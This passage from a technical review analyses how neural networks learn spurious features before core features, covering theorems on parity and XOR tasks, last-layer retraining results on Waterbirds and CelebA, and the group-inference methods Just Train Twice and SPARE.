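When the training set was limited, the delay also worsened final performance. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 fixed examples of the parity task, and many of the networks ended up with little correlation to the core feature. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights, especially when the spurious feature was complex and q was high. In a separate test with 40,000 examples, raising q also made the final result considerably worse.

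A similar relationship appeared in images that paired a truck or an automobile, the core feature, with a second picture, the spurious feature. From easiest to hardest, the second picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a dress or coat. At q = 0.95, the harder spurious pairs harmed the final result less. Networks pretrained on other images were much less sensitive to q and to the difficulty of the spurious feature. Pretraining had often given them a usable representation of the core feature before they saw the new data, so these networks are of little use for measuring how quickly a network learns that feature from scratch.

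In a harder version, the network had to tell cats from dogs, with trucks and automobiles as the spurious feature. On balanced data, the correlation between its output and the core feature was 0.70 after training at q = 0.5 but 0.375 after training at q = 0.95, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 85% to about 69%. Telling trucks from automobiles is far from trivial, so a spurious feature can hold back a core feature without being as simple as a color.

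### What the 2024 calculation assumes

The gradient gap and the slowdown each hold at a particular point in training, but Qiu and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training leads from one to the other. They say they don't attempt to analyze the whole process.

The theorem on learning the spurious feature uses layer-wise training, which differs from what practitioners do. The procedure takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights and sets to zero every hidden weight whose gradient is below average. It then freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights. A network trained this way learns the spurious parity from n^O(s) examples if c is much larger than s. It also needs on the order of 2^s neurons, so that some start with the right pattern of signs on the spurious inputs.

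This procedure cannot produce the second stage of the argument. After the thresholding step, the hidden layer keeps only the weights on spurious inputs and does not change again, so the network can never learn the core feature.

To calculate the slowdown, Qiu and colleagues therefore start from a different network, which they assume has already split into two parts. One part gives exactly the best spurious output, log(q/(1 − q)) times the feature. The other has an output near zero and is free to learn, and the factor 4q(1 − q) applies to its weights. In their experiments, neurons separated roughly in this way, but they consider it particularly hard to prove that the two groups stay separate. The calculation also doesn't explain why any neurons would remain free while the spurious feature is growing.

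### XOR with a linear spurious feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove how one network changes during training instead of making these assumptions. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two inputs differ. The third input, x₃, equals the label with probability q, and the others are random. The core feature therefore has degree 2 and the spurious feature, x₃, has degree 1. None of the strength conditions predicts that the network will learn the spurious feature first, because the core pattern in the first two inputs has length √2, the spurious input has length 1, and neither is noisy.

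The network is the two-layer ReLU network with the factor 1/p introduced at the start. Each neuron begins with a hidden weight vector of length θ in a random direction and an output weight of +θ or −θ, where θ is small. SGD trains both layers at the same time, with the same learning rate η and a fresh batch at every step. The loss is twice the usual logistic loss, so the gradient factor starts at 1 instead of ½.

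The new theorem builds on an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow, which also serves as its baseline. Glasgow's proof covers the same data with q = ½, where there is no spurious correlation. In that case, this kind of network learns XOR from about d examples, multiplied by a power of log d.

The proof divides training into three phases. The step counts below leave out constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | Main change |
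|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Spurious weights take the sign of their neuron's output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | Spurious weights grow geometrically and dominate every neuron |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Spurious growth slows while the core weights stay small |

### Sign alignment and exponential growth

Let a be a neuron's output weight and w₃ its hidden weight on the spurious input. While the network's outputs are close to zero, each step changes w₃ by about

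η · (q − ½) · a.

The factor q − ½ arises because the neuron is active for about half of the examples, and the label times x₃ averages 2q − 1. w₃ increases if a is positive and decreases if a is negative. At the start, w₃ has the wrong sign in half of the neurons. But a typical entry of a random vector of length θ is only θ/√d, and each step moves w₃ by an amount proportional to ηθ. All the signs therefore match very quickly, which completes phase Ia.

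If a neuron's weights a and w₃ are both positive, it raises the output when x₃ is +1, and if both are negative, it lowers the output when x₃ is −1. Either way, it makes the network follow x₃. From then on, each weight grows faster as the other gets larger in magnitude, so both grow geometrically at a rate of roughly η(q − ½) per step.

The core feature grows more slowly because most of the gradient contributions to its weights cancel, as with the strong XOR cue discussed earlier. The core weights can grow only from examples where the core inputs determine whether the neuron is active.

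Such examples are rare at first because the core part of a neuron's weights is only about 1/√d of the whole. Their frequency is proportional to the length of the core part, so that part also grows geometrically, initially at about 0.4η per step, which is the same as the spurious rate at q = 0.9. The spurious feature leads because it gets a push proportional to θ from the first step, without first having to compound, while the core part starts at about θ/√d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a head start of a factor of about 100.

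LaBonte and Muthukumar write that the core feature is learned slowly in this phase but is not yet suppressed. Their gradient formula suggests that suppression begins sooner, which is consistent with their proof because the proof needs only an upper bound on the core feature's growth. Once w₃ is several times θ, the spurious input almost always determines whether the neuron is active. Solving the approximate growth equations for one neuron shows that its core part grows by a total factor of only e^(1/(2q − 1)), or about 3.5 at q = 0.9, before this effect stops it.

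By the end of phase Ib, the spurious weight is the largest part of every neuron, and the network's prediction equals x₃ on nearly all inputs. Qiu and colleagues instead assumed a split network, in which some neurons are still free to learn the core feature. Their factor 4q(1 − q) may therefore understate the delay at this stage, because it accounts only for the smaller gradient factors, not for the neurons dominated by the spurious weight.

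The theory for this phase applies to any fixed q above ½. LaBonte and Muthukumar approximate the loss near an output of zero, but unlike the linearized analyses in the last section, they keep the network nonlinear in its weights. A linear approximation around the starting weights would miss the reinforcement between a and w₃, because that reinforcement comes from training both layers.

### Suppression by large majority margins

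In phase II, the outputs are too large for that approximation, so LaBonte and Muthukumar work with the margins instead. Since the same neurons are active for almost all examples with the same x₃, nearly every majority example has a margin close to some positive value γ, and nearly every minority example has a margin close to −γ. The value of γ is proportional to the average squared spurious weight.

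Each step then changes a spurious weight by an amount proportional to

η · w₃ · (q − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

When γ is near zero, ψ(γ) is ½ and the growth is still geometric. As γ increases, ψ(γ) approaches 1 and the growth slows, because majority examples with large margins contribute little gradient.

The same loss of gradient affects the core weights. Their growth rate is at most proportional to e^(−γ) times the largest squared spurious weight, apart from a very small term. In the proof, γ rises throughout the phase, so e^(−γ) keeps falling. The core gradient is small because the majority margins make most examples contribute less to the gradient, and because the large spurious weights prevent the core inputs from determining which neurons are active. By the end of phase II, the core weights have grown from their starting size by a factor of no more than a power of log d,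 which isn't enough to offset their initial disadvantage of 1/√d.

Minority examples still push the spurious weights down and the core weights up. If they make up a large enough share of the data, they can stop γ from growing, so the theorem assumes a limit on their number.

### The theorem and its main condition

The theorem covers a training run of about log d/η steps. With probability approaching 1 as d grows, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The network then behaves like a classifier that uses only x₃.

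Memorization cannot explain this failure, because SGD uses each batch only once. A lack of minority examples cannot explain it either, because the batches must be much larger than d · log⁶ d. If the minority share were 1/log² d, which the theorem allows, each batch would contain more than d · log⁴ d minority examples, and the network would still misclassify nearly all minority examples.

The comparison with XOR alone has two versions, and each differs slightly from Glasgow's setting. If the starting weight size θ shrinks like a power of 1/log d, the batches can be about as large as Glasgow's, but the theorem covers a training run shorter by a factor of log log d, which is only about 2.6 when d is a million. If θ shrinks like a power of 1/d, the number of steps matches Glasgow's exactly, but the network needs far larger batches. LaBonte and Muthukumar also suggest that such small starting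 weights slow the learning of XOR further, so some of the failure in this second version could come from the starting weights rather than the spurious feature.

The main condition is that the minority share, 1 − q, must vanish faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows. It comes from the growth formula in phase II. The spurious weights stop growing when ψ(γ) = q, which means

γ = log(q/(1 − q)).

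This is the same output that Qiu and colleagues derived for a network that uses only the spurious feature. The proof requires γ to keep rising until the end of the run, when it is about log log d. The value at which γ stops rising must therefore be above log log d, which requires q/(1 − q) to exceed log d. When the minority is small, this is nearly the same as requiring its share to be below 1/log d.

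The condition describes a sequence of problems in which the minority share becomes negligible compared with 1/log d, which is about 0.22 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for a million. Any single data set could belong to such a sequence or not, so these numbers can't be used as thresholds for Waterbirds, which has a minority share of 0.05. If q stays at 0.95 as d grows, the condition eventually fails.

The paper's simulation of the three phases used 100 inputs, 10 neurons, batches of 5,000 examples and q = 0.9. As in the theory, the spurious weights grew first and the core weights remained small. But the simulation was far from the theorem's conditions, which require the number of neurons to be much greater than log⁵ d, or about 2,000 for d = 100 inputs. The agreement suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on the extreme settings in the proof, although one small example can't show how widely it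 applies.

The theorem also covers only one pair of degrees. It shows that a linear feature (degree one) can hold back a product of two inputs (degree two) under ordinary SGD. The claim that the gap widens exponentially with the difference in degree still relies on analyses of the first gradients and of layer-wise training.

The theorem also does not extend to unlimited training. When the run ends, the core gradient is small but not zero, and the proof does not bound the core weights afterward. For any particular number of inputs and any minority share above zero, γ has a finite stopping point. If γ reaches that point, the spurious weights stop growing, and the argument that suppression keeps getting stronger no longer holds. With a constant minority share and enough inputs, γ reaches its stopping point before the run ends.

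## Whether the core feature catches up, and what remains of the spurious one

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network can fail to learn an XOR core feature during a whole training run, but only when the minority share shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. A real data set has a fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. Its minority examples eventually stop the spurious weights from growing, so the core feature can catch up. In that case, early reliance on the spurious feature causes lasting failure only if training ends too soon, or if the training data stop increasing the core weights before they are large enough.

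### What happens at a fixed minority share

With q fixed, the typical margin γ has a finite stopping point of log(q/(1 − q)), or 2.2 at q = 0.9. If γ overshoots it, the spurious weights shrink. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggested that this shrinkage could weaken the suppression enough for the network to learn XOR later in training.

Their simulations support the idea. In networks of 10 neurons with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, the weights on the spurious feature grew geometrically and then shrank, and several neurons acquired large weights on the core feature around step 500. Networks of 50 neurons eventually classified both groups perfectly when the minority share was large, but the minority margins remained strongly negative when it was small.

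### A crossing time for one neuron

LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimate how long the core feature takes to catch up. They follow a single neuron with a core weight, a spurious weight and an output weight. They assume the output weight always equals the spurious weight in size, which their proof shows is nearly true in the second phase. The neuron's majority margin is the output weight times the sum of the other two weights, and its minority margin is the output weight times their difference.

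Write m for log(q/(1 − q)). While the core weight is negligible, the majority margin is the square of the spurious weight. It settles at m, so the spurious weight settles at √m. The gradient factor then averages 2q(1 − q) over all examples. The core weight grows at this rate times the square of the output weight, which is m. Starting from w₀, it therefore grows exponentially and reaches the size of the spurious weight at time

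log(√m / w₀) / (2q(1 − q)m),

where time is the learning rate times the number of steps. At this point the minority margin passes zero, and the neuron begins to get minority examples right. The table uses w₀ = 0.01.

| Majority share q | Spurious margin m | Growth rate of the core weight | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.28 | 18.4 |
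| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.01 | about 400 |

The growth rate includes the slowdown by 4q(1 − q) that Qiu and colleagues calculated, but a larger output weight partly offsets it. As q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average gradient factor falls to about a ninth of its value, while the growth rate falls only to about a quarter. The core weight's starting size matters less than q because it enters through a logarithm. If the core weight starts ten times smaller, the crossing comes about 6 units later at q = 0.9 and about 25 units later at q = 0.99.

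The formula counts time from a point when the spurious weight has already settled. A neuron that has just finished the first phase needs additional time to reach that point, during which its core weight changes only by a constant factor. The formula also leaves out the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate that this effect shifts the crossing by an amount that depends on q but not on w₀.

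This result comes from a one-neuron model and is not a theorem about a network, so there is reason to use its numbers cautiously. The proof for the whole network gives only an upper limit on how fast the core weight grows. The one-neuron model assumes that the weight grows at that limit, so the true crossing could come later.

Second, the model puts both features in one neuron. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute XOR, and the smallest network that classifies it optimally has four neurons. In the simulations, the neurons with large core weights had small spurious weights.

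Third, the formula is wrong when the correlation is weak. The growth rate peaks near q = 0.82 and falls to zero at q = 0.5, because the model ties the output weight to the spurious weight. The formula therefore predicts that a network never learns XOR when there is no spurious correlation, which contradicts Glasgow's proof. It is more plausible for large q, where it gives a finite but rapidly growing delay.

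### Unlimited and limited data

In parity experiments by Qiu and colleagues, networks given unlimited fresh examples learned the core feature even at q = 0.99. This is consistent with the delay being finite for every q below 1.

With a fixed training set, training longer may not help the core feature catch up. A network can memorize its minority examples, and once their margins are large, those examples barely change the core weights.

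Qiu and colleagues found a lasting loss in a hard task with staircase functions, as they did when networks had to tell cats from dogs. The core staircase function had degree 14, the spurious one had degree 10, and the training set had 60,000 examples. Networks trained on balanced data reached a correlation of 0.76 with the core feature, which corresponds to 88% accuracy. Networks trained at q = 0.9 reached 0.56, or 78% accuracy. Because networks trained on balanced data did better on the same task, its difficulty alone does not explain the loss.

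### How much of the spurious feature remains

Qiu and colleagues assume that the network has learned both features and that its output is the sum of a core part and a spurious part. There is some evidence for this in image networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a network's class scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

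As before, c and s are the core and spurious contributions to the margin. Qiu and colleagues write that the best value of s goes to 0 as c grows without limit. Their own loss function gives a different answer. For a fixed c, the best s is where the two groups' pushes on it cancel:

q / (1 + e^(c+s)) = (1 − q) / (1 + e^(c−s)).

When c is large, this becomes the condition from the two-feature logistic example, and the solution is again

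s = ½·log(q/(1 − q)),

which is zero only at q = 0.5.

As c goes to infinity, the loss goes to zero for any fixed s, so in the limit s = 0 is no better than any other value. But at every finite c, a single value of s minimizes the loss, and when q is above 0.5 that value is always larger than ½·log(q/(1 − q)). The table gives solutions of the equation.

| Core contribution c | Best s at q = 0.9 | Minority margin | Best s at q = 0.99 | Minority margin |
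|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 4.60 | −4.60 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 3.65 | −2.65 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 2.92 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 1.61 |
| Very large | 1.10 | Very large | 2.30 | Very large |

The spurious contribution therefore never falls below half of its original value, however well the network learns the core feature. This idealized network still classifies minority examples correctly, despite their flipped backgrounds, once c exceeds s. This happens at c = 1.4 for q = 0.9 and at c = 2.6 for q = 0.99.

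In real data, though, the core signal is weaker in some examples than in others. At q = 0.99, a flipped background lowers the margin by at least 4.6. If a duck is half hidden by reeds, its core feature might contribute only 1 to the margin, and the network would then classify the image by its background.

The correction also changes the explanation for why spurious features persist. Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining spurious contribution to limited training time, since c can never become infinite in practice. But by the corrected formula, the contribution would remain however long the network trained, which supports their conclusion more strongly than their own argument does. The one-neuron model of LaBonte and Muthukumar has the same limit, and its spurious weight would end at about 71% of the value at which it first settled.

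Qiu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account. They trained networks on a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10. When q was high, a linear classifier could still extract the spurious feature from the hidden layer after long training, and the weights of the neurons that carried it stayed large. Regularization did not change this. With q around 0.6, both measures declined as the network learned the core feature. The formula gives a lasting contribution of 0.2 at q = 0.6 and 1.1 at q = 0.9.

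### Separate neurons for the two features

In the same parity experiments, the neurons split into two groups. Spurious neurons had large weights on the spurious inputs and kept them. Core neurons, whose weights on the spurious inputs had not risen sharply at the start, slowly developed large weights on the core inputs. In a four-layer network trained on staircase functions, neurons of each type took input mainly from neurons of the same type in the layer below.

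Qiu and colleagues explain why a spurious neuron does not later become a core neuron. Suppose its spurious weights are so large that the spurious inputs alone determine whether it is active. Among examples with the same label and spurious inputs, it is then active for all or none. If the rest of the network also responds equally to every version of the core feature, these examples all have the same gradient factor. But each core input is +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half, because the other core inputs can give the same product either way. The examples' contributions to the gradient of that input's weight therefore cancel exactly.

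Qiu and colleagues' condition for a neuron getting stuck is that each of its spurious weights is larger than all its core weights combined. That isn't quite sufficient when there are several spurious inputs, because their contributions can cancel and leave the core inputs to determine whether the neuron is active. The result also assumes an idealized response from the rest of the network. But it explains how a neuron can get stuck, and they point out that a small network might run out of free neurons and never learn the core feature.

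The two papers differ on how neurons become free to learn the core feature. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, some neurons never picked up the spurious feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, the spurious weight comes to dominate every neuron, and some can learn XOR only after that weight has shrunk. This is probably because the papers use different spurious features. Any neuron can align with the single input in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, but the degree-4 parity in Qiu and colleagues' experiments needs neurons that start with a suitable pattern of signs, so many remain unused.

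The evidence that the features use separate neurons is weaker for image networks. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of trained networks twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons that received substantial weights.

| Data set | Neurons used for the core feature | Neurons used for the spurious feature | Neurons used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
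| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Stacked images | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

Removing the shared neurons did little harm; on Waterbirds, the correlation with the core feature fell from 0.83 to 0.78. The small overlap, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the network has separated the features, is about what chance would produce. The Waterbirds network had 1,622 active neurons before the refit, and random sets of 135 and 72 of them would share six on average. For CelebA, with 1,449 active neurons, the expected overlap is about 14. The counts show that a small set of neurons is enough to predict each feature, but not that training reduced the overlap between the two sets.

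### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives the spurious one too much weight, replacing only its output weights might repair it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting. They trained a network normally, kept its hidden layers, and fit a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out data in which all groups were equally common.

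Before using the method, they checked what networks had learned from Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of the data with different shares of majority-group images, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain gray background.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
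| q = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| q = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, the networks recognized birds almost equally well regardless of the majority share in their training data. Even the network trained with no minority examples reached 94.0% accuracy.

The network in the last line never saw a natural background in this training, yet it did about as badly on normal images as the one trained at q = 0.95. Some of the worst-group error on Waterbirds may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds rather than from a learned correlation, which is the usual explanation.

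In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied the method to networks trained in different ways, including group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training method | Before retraining the last layer | After retraining |
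|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90% |

Group DRO was almost 22 points better than ordinary training before last-layer retraining and slightly worse afterward. After retraining, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points on any of the study's six data sets, which included satellite images, chest X-rays and online comments. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly weight the learned features better and do little to improve the features themselves.

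These networks were all pretrained on other images or text, so they may have had some of the core features before training on the biased data. Qiu and colleagues note that a network trained on Waterbirds from random weights fails to learn the core feature. The Waterbirds results therefore show that biased training does not destroy a good representation of birds, but they are weaker evidence that it can create one.

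Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks, ResNet-20s, without pretraining. The spurious feature was again a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of the image, and the core feature, in the bottom half, was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. At q = 1, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear classifier could still recover the digits and clothing well from the last hidden layer, but not the vehicles. At q = 0.95 and q = 0.99, it could recover all three almost as accurately as a network trained only on the bottom halves.

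This fills a gap in the stacked-image experiments of Shah and colleagues, which tested only q = 1 and measured only which features the output depended on. A network's hidden layers can represent a core feature that its predictions ignore, but this is less likely when the core feature is much more complex than the spurious one and no example contradicts the spurious one.

### Why a new last layer helps

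Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that retraining shrinks the output weights of the spurious neurons. On balanced data, q is 0.5, so the best contribution from the spurious feature is zero, however well the network has learned the core feature. They compared the average output weights of the two groups of neurons before and after retraining with a strong penalty on large weights.

| Last layer | Parity, core weight | Parity, spurious weight | Staircase, core weight | Staircase, spurious weight |
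|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Retraining on balanced data almost eliminated the spurious neurons' contribution to the output. The core weights also shrank, so retraining helped because the spurious weights shrank more, not because the core neurons became stronger.

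The formula for s also predicts that retraining should help most when q is high and c is still small, because the spurious contribution is largest then. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues saw the greatest improvement early in training. Adding a few minority examples also makes a large difference when q is near 1. Lowering q from 0.99 to 0.9 halves the lasting spurious contribution, from 2.3 to 1.1. In the experiments, a small amount of balanced data brought most of the benefit.

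The formula does not explain why retraining on biased data also helps. Retraining raised the ratio of core to spurious weights from 1.6 to 3.6 in the parity task and from 1.8 to 2.1 in the staircase task, although q had not changed. The strong penalty may be the reason. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found a similar effect on standard benchmarks, where retraining could greatly improve worst-group accuracy with group labels used only to choose between models.

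*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (2025) tested one possible reason why retraining the last layer on held-out data makes a network more robust. Late in training, a network's last hidden layer tends to map all training examples of a class to nearly the same point, an effect known as neural collapse. Held-out examples should be less collapsed, and the hypothesis was that this lets gradient descent find a more robust last layer, but the experiments did not support it.

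### When retraining is not enough

Retraining can only use the features the hidden layers have already learned. On Qiu and colleagues' staircase and cats-and-dogs tasks, where the networks had limited data, it recovered only part of the loss.

| Task | Trained on biased data | After retraining on balanced data | Trained on balanced data throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase functions, q = 0.9 | 78% | 81% | 88% |
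| Cats and dogs with vehicles, q = 0.95 | 69% | 78% | 85% |

Training a new last layer closed about a third of the gap in the first task and about half in the second. The rest is damage to the features themselves, at least as measured by a linear classifier. The spurious feature in these tasks was fairly complex too, so lasting damage doesn't require an especially simple shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining on the original training set works significantly less well than retraining on held-out data. This is likely because the network has memorized the minority examples in its training set. It can classify them without the core feature, so they provide little information about which neurons would help with new minority examples.

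Better features raise the limit on what retraining can achieve. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected worst-group accuracy after retraining, while strong regularization made little difference on most data sets. With a more modern pretrained network, worst-group accuracy reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On the satellite images, which are grouped by world region and cover 62 types of land use and building, the highest worst-group accuracy was 50%.

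LaBonte and Muthukumar see the separate groups of neurons in their simulations as support for last-layer retraining. But in the case their main theorem describes, the core weights stay tiny in every neuron, so a retrained last layer would have no core neurons to emphasize.

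## Whether the two features are learned in separate phases

Retraining the last layer on balanced data requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and most data sets lack these labels. Several methods try to infer the groups from a network's behavior early in training. They assume that the network at that stage responds to the spurious feature but hardly at all to the core one, so the examples it misclassifies are likely to be minority examples. How well these methods work is therefore evidence about the order in which networks learn the two features.

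### Learned faster and learned before

A network can learn the spurious feature faster than the core feature while learning both at the same time. In the linear two-feature example with B = 2 and q = 0.95, both contributions grow from the first step, but the spurious one grows 3.6 times as fast. The phases are more separate in the cubic network of Deng and colleagues. When the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core one, its weight grows sharply after the core weight has grown by only about 16%. For a while, the output then depends almost entirely on the spurious feature.

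Whether the phases are separate affects how well the network's mistakes identify minority examples. The margin is c + s on majority examples and c − s on minority ones, where c and s are the contributions of the core and spurious features. While c is still close to zero for every example, the margin is positive on the majority and negative on the minority, so the network misclassifies exactly the minority examples. Once c has grown, it varies from image to image. Suppose s is 1 and two waterbirds appear on land. A gull in plain view might have a c of 2, and a gull half hidden by grass might have a c of 0.2. The network classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly, so its mistakes identify only the minority examples that are also hard to recognize.

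Learning the spurious feature faster than the core feature is enough to reveal the minority examples only if the core feature's contribution is nearly the same for all examples of a class, as it is in the linear example. If the network learns the spurious feature before the core feature, variation in the core feature's contribution is harmless.

### Two ways to use an early network

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the early network's mistakes.

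1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add many copies of them to the training set and train a new network on the result.

The user chooses when to stop training the first network and how many copies of misclassified examples to add, using validation data with group labels. In the settings Yang and colleagues describe for classifying hair color in CelebA, the first network trains for one epoch and misclassifies about a tenth of the training set. The method repeats each of these images 50 times, which makes the training set about six times as large.

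Blond men, the worst group, are so rare that they make up at most about a twelfth of the misclassified images. Yang and colleagues also found that the groups inferred by Just Train Twice followed hair color more closely than gender, the spurious feature. Yet the method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.7% to 81.5% in their comparison. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the minority group.

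SPARE, short for "separate early and resample", is the method of Yang and colleagues. It uses differences between outputs instead of mistakes.

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into clusters with similar outputs. The number of clusters comes from the silhouette score, which compares an example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.
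3. Train on batches in which examples from small clusters appear more often.

SPARE samples each example with a probability inversely proportional to a power of its cluster's size. With a power of 1, every cluster in a class has the same total chance of being sampled. When the silhouette score is below 0.9, meaning the clusters are less distinct, SPARE uses a power of 2 or 3, which gives smaller clusters a higher total chance than larger ones.

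### Why outputs can separate the groups

SPARE relies on a separability result from Yang and colleagues, which follows from their growth theorem for the near-linear first phase of training. In that phase, the core feature adds the same amount to the margin of every example in a class, the spurious feature raises the margins of majority examples and lowers those of minority examples, and the rest of each margin is noise.

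All three parts grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the gap between the groups stays the same size relative to the noise. If the gap is much larger than the noise, the outputs within a class form two clusters.

This requires less than Just Train Twice does. Suppose both features have strength 1, the two classes are equally common, and q is 0.95. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.3 along the core directions and 0.03 along the spurious ones. Apart from a common growth factor, the core feature adds 0.50 to every margin, the spurious feature adds or subtracts 0.45, and the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.21.

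The average margin is 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority. The early network misclassifies only about 41% of the minority, so a method that selects misclassified examples misses more than half of that group. But the two averages are more than four standard deviations apart, so a margin threshold halfway between them puts about 98% of each group on the correct side.

In this example the core feature contributes slightly more than the spurious one, so the network hasn't learned the spurious feature faster. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues also require the spurious feature to be stronger than the core one, but the corollary holds without this condition. The corollary does depend on the data model, in which the core feature is one fixed vector for each class.

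### SPARE's results

Yang and colleagues compared SPARE with earlier methods on four data sets. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The fourth column shows the best earlier method that trains without group labels, and the last column shows group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Best earlier method | SPARE | Group DRO |
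|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE beats the best earlier method by 21.1 points on UrbanCars and by 5.6, 3.1 and 1.5 points on the other three data sets. The paper's introduction also mentions a gain of up to 42.9%, which matches SPARE's lead over the two weakest rivals on UrbanCars. The closest rival on the other three data sets was Correct-N-Contrast, another two-stage method. Yang and colleagues could not run it successfully on UrbanCars, so the 21.1-point lead does not reflect a comparison with it.

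In UrbanCars, the network has to tell urban cars from country cars, and the two spurious features are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. Each agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. With Just Train Twice, the result depended on how long the first network trained. When it trained for one epoch, the final network lost 8.1 points of accuracy when only the background disagreed with the label and 13.3 when only the object did. When it trained for two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. With SPARE, they were 5.3 and 3.1 points. Yang and colleagues explain that a method that finds only part of the minority has to weight that part heavily, which strengthens any other correlation in that part.

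Only part of these gains is evidence that early outputs separate the groups. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with the copying step of Just Train Twice and reached 86.2%, compared with 83.1% for Just Train Twice with its own groups. Replacing the copying step with SPARE's sampling raised this to 91.6%. So about 3 of the 8.5 points came from better groups and the rest from SPARE's sampling. Both results with the copying step varied by about 3.5 points between runs.

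A more direct test is how much of the minority each method finds. In the nine ImageNet classes where Yang and colleagues had found the link between insects and green leaves, SPARE identified 92.8% of the minority and Just Train Twice identified 82.6%. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%. The published scores for this group are all consistent with 26 test images, which would make the gain three images. Just Train Twice did equally well on these frog images, but its accuracy on the minority insect images fell from 91.7% to 75.0%.

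### Staircase functions

Qiu and colleagues built data on which a network learns the core and spurious features at the same time. Both features are staircase functions. A staircase of degree d takes d inputs, each +1 or −1, and adds up d terms:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d

The thresholded version amounts to a majority vote among the terms. It is +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. For the inputs +1, −1, −1, the terms are +1, −1 and +1, so the sum is 1 and the value is +1.

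Each term of a staircase helps a little in predicting the label, unlike part of a parity. In a staircase of degree 14, every term has a correlation of about 0.21 with the label. The first term is a single input, x₁, so a network that has found only that term can classify about 60% of examples correctly.

Learning the first term also makes the second one easier to learn. The label correlates with the product x₁x₂ but not with x₂ alone, so at the start, a neuron that ignores x₁ gets no useful gradient on its weight for x₂. Once the neuron has a large weight on x₁, it is active mainly when x₁ is +1. On those examples x₁x₂ equals x₂, so x₂ correlates with the label and its weight starts to grow. Neurons that are active for a particular combination of x₁ and x₂ can learn to use x₃ in the same way. The loss therefore falls in steps, which gives the function its name.

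A core staircase and a spurious staircase both have this kind of easy first step. In the harder version of the task, the spurious function has degree 10, the core function has degree 14, and q is 0.9. A term in the spurious staircase has a correlation of about 0.25 with the spurious feature. The imbalance between groups multiplies this by 2q − 1, or 0.8, so the first spurious input has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label. The first core input has about the same correlation, so the network begins to learn both staircases at once.

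How much of each feature the network learns depends on the two degrees and on q. Qiu and colleagues consider this pattern closer to real training than parity is, partly because the loss curves look more like those on real data sets.

### Comparing inferred groups with the true minority

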